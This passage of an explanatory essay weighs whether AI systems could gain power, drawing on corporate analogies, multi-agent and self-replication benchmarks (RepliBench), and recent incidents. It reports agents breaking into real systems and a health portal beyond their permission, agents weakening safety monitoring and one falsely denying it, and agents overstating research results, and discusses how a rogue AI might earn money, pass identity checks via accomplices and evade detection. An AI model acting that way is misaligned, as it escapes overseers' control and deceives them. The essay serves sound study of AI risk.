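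She is less sure that AI would get a place in society. Bob's power depends on whether he has a job, is a citizen and is listened to, and humans could deny machines all of this. If a company sells an AI's work, the company normally keeps the money. Even with wages, an AI twice as smart as anyone else would get a larger share of what everybody can buy, not technology twice as good. Employers also have a reason to avoid an AI whose values they can't check, and might prefer a slightly less capable person with good software.

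Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power rests on similar reasoning. These limits protect people well if everyone keeps to them, but an AI could get around them if just one person or company lent it an account. It might also gain influence without being paid. Grace gives the example of an AI that writes advertisements good enough for its employer while slipping in something that slightly furthers its own goals.

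### Companies

A large company can do things far beyond any individual, and both sides use companies as evidence. Bengio regards a corporation as a special kind of artificial intelligence with people as its parts. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but such a vague instruction is hard to enforce, so in effect we tell them to maximise profit within the law. A company may then keep polluting because the fine is smaller than the profit, or lobby the government to change the law. Bengio expects more powerful companies to find more of these loopholes.

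Grace takes the standard argument for an AI catastrophe and replaces the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and their abilities far exceed any person's. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future and ruin it. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much. Perhaps companies are less dangerous because they consist of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. In that case, she says, the argument about AI has to include these conditions and show that AI doesn't meet them.

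Bengio's essay, published the following year, doesn't mention Grace, but it asks readers to imagine AI systems that could be smarter than the largest corporations and could run without humans to carry out their actions. A company's employees can refuse an order, leak documents or resign, and its owners need the same air as everyone else, whereas a rogue AI would have no such people inside it.

It isn't clear, though, how much a company's members restrain it. Bengio says that people in a corporation may mostly not perceive the consequences of its overall behaviour, so they can't be relied on to restrain it. Courts, regulators and competitors also restrain companies from outside, and they could restrain an AI as long as it wasn't much stronger than they were. An AI that depended on people to run power stations and repair its computers would still have something like a workforce, even if those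 people didn't know they were working for it. Bengio's distinction matters most for an AI that no longer needed these workers, and human-level thinking alone wouldn't free it from needing them.

Companies also get much of their strength from many people working towards the same end. Grace likewise thinks the outcome with AI depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and what they use it for. She reasons that systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. But most of that thinking might go into tasks people had assigned, leaving too little for the systems to pursue their own goals and gain power quickly. A hundred million copies that all did their jobs would be less of a threat than one million that secretly worked together on something else.

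## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

Researchers can now settle parts of the dispute by testing AI agents directly, instead of relying on comparisons with people and companies. For example, they can test whether many agents working together achieve more than one agent working alone.

### Teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repairs and planning in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tried 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. In some teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In others the agents discussed the problem as equals, or worked separately and a program combined their answers. The members of a team shared a total computing budget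 equal to a single agent's.

The teams did best at financial analysis, where the average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a team with a coordinator. This work divides easily because one agent can follow the news about a merger while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent scored 0.568 while every kind of team scored between 0.170 and 0.346. One team used separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and make the object, although the agent that made the object could have done all of it in three moves. Teams were also slightly worse at software repairs. The average effect over all the tasks was a loss of 0.3%, with results ranging from a gain of 81% to a loss of 70%.

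On web research, agents that discussed their findings did 9% better than a single agent, while agents that worked separately did 35% worse. Teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models may therefore gain less from teamwork on today's tasks, though they could attempt harder ones where it still helps.

This is only indirect evidence about Bengio's copies. The largest teams had four agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents also communicated in writing, so the experiment tested teamwork, not the pooling of weight changes. A fixed budget makes sense for studying how a company should spend its money, but a million copies on a million machines would each have their own computing power. Such a population could leave a Minecraft task to one copy and do no worse than a single agent, though the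 other 999,999 would add almost nothing.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n copies, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of the work can't be divided among copies, a hundred copies finish about 9 times faster than one, and a million copies just under 10 times faster. If only 0.1% can't be divided, a million copies finish about 1,000 times faster. So the speedup from a huge workforce depends mostly on how much of the work can't be divided. These figures leave out the time the copies would spend coordinating.

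In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried to measure the overhead of coordination with up to 32 agents building web applications such as an online shop. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. Total use rose with every increase in the number of agents, so a single agent built the same application with the fewest tokens, and the low point at eight doesn't show that eight is the best team size. The token counts also don't reflect quality or speed, and they come from a single model. The results support the general point that coordination overhead grows with the number of agents, but they give little evidence of where the limit is.

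### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI research is a larger test, and Bengio's later argument depends on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

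Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts may be compatible. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that improves itself without them. AI could also contribute a lot without speeding up progress, if each advance takes more work than the last. Still, the head of a lab has commercial reasons to describe its progress impressively, and the October report specifically examined whether progress was accelerating.

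The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary of their assessment, reports that Anthropic's models were improving at an estimated 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

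Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

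Doubling the speed of a research field is a big effect, but it is far from the leap to superintelligence within months that Bengio thinks possible. One likely reason is that today's agents are not copies of a top researcher. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training method to match one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and they overstated their results. It seems that current models can take over much of the labour of research but are still weak at finding new ideas, and that running more of them doesn't fix this.

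### Earning money and keeping it

An AI acting against its operators would need computers to run on and a way to pay for them. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that an AI might have to complete to copy itself and keep the copies running. The tasks involve obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, and setting up copies that last. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of the tasks in 9 groups. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

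Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is generous, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Nobody reacts to the failures in a test, but a real cloud provider might close the account after the second one.

Newer models do better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute wrote that two models had reached success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, but it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The models of late 2026 are stronger still, so they may score higher.

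Agents have improved even faster at work that people pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

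Models did less well when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its jobs. In November Epoch published results that included newer models, and none of the six met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

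The difference between 41.3% and zero probably comes from both the tasks and the standard. A freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants, and the agent only has to match one professional. Epoch's staff were grading work they do themselves, so they knew what a good version looked like and which findings mattered. An agent pursuing its own plan would be in a situation closer to Epoch's tasks, since nobody would write it a brief. But it wouldn't have to meet Epoch's standard to make money, since many people earn a living from work that Epoch wouldn't publish.

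But an agent that earns money does not necessarily control it. If an agent completes a $500 project using $50 of computing, the other $450 goes to whoever runs the agent. Karnofsky's calculation assumed that copies could earn money and use it to rent more hardware. The Remote Labor Index supports the assumption that they could earn money, but renting hardware requires an account the agent controls, and identity checks were one of the obstacles the models failed to overcome in RepliBench. A human accomplice could get the agent past those checks, but the agent would then depend on the accomplice. It would also have to keep avoiding detection, because rented computers have to be paid for every month.

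### Proofs, drugs and laboratory work

How fast AI can learn depends on how fast anyone can check its answers. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles two other central problems of mathematical analysis in every dimension.

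Drug approval is much slower than checking the proof, which took about a day. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Pinker's argument that knowledge requires testing against reality thus applies to the drug but hardly at all to the proof. Most tasks fall between the two, and an AI that could choose how to gain power would presumably avoid those that need anything like a clinical trial. A rogue AI might also ignore the rules that protect patients, which cause part of the delay in medicine, but it would still have to wait to see how a drug affected people's lungs.

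Physical skill is another obstacle. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, while others had only the internet. Both groups had little experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, and the difference was not significant.

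With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. But its result contrasts sharply with those for biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out by hand are different abilities, which supports Grace's point that a lot of know-how isn't written down. The need for such know-how offers less protection against an AI that hires experienced people, because they already have the skill that the novices lacked.

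### Agents with real access

Companies now give agents access that testers used to simulate. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They don't need a person to type for them, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 CAPTCHA story.

A Dot has no resources of its own. It spends its user's money, and the user can disconnect it. Many people will probably give agents more access as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But each subscriber to a consumer product decides alone, and an AI looking for access would need only some of them to be careless.

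In other cases, agents got access that nobody meant to give them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

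The models were wrong about where they were partly because Anthropic had misinformed them, so their actions were not the same as deliberate wrongdoing. But they also had evidence that the setting was real, and they should have stopped when they found it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September, about three months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more than the damage for the argument about power, because Pinker's remedy of switching off a misbehaving machine works only after someone with the authority to act finds out.

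OpenAI described two stranger cases on 20 October, according to ABC News. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. These cases come closest to what Bengio fears, because an agent that removes a restriction to finish an ordinary task is treating freedom from control as a useful subgoal. They don't show that the agents sought that freedom for any purpose beyond the task.

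None of these disclosures describes an agent that kept control of an outside system for long, built up money, or followed a plan to gain power. The agents gained access without permission, which roughly matches the 2025 tests, in which RepliBench's models were better at obtaining access than at setting up copies that lasted. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies can disclose only the incidents they notice, and they are more likely to notice a clumsy break-in than an agent that stays hidden. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without also knowing how many tasks agents completed harmlessly.

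Tests and incidents differ more in what they show about why agents do these things. In RepliBench, the institute told models to acquire resources, so a high score is not evidence that they would try unprompted. The incidents give some evidence about that, and they mostly suggest that agents were careless in pursuing an assigned task. More capable models should get better at passing identity checks and setting up lasting deployments, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to do. It is much less clear that they will become more careful, since the Claude models that broke into real systems had evidence that those systems were real and carried on.
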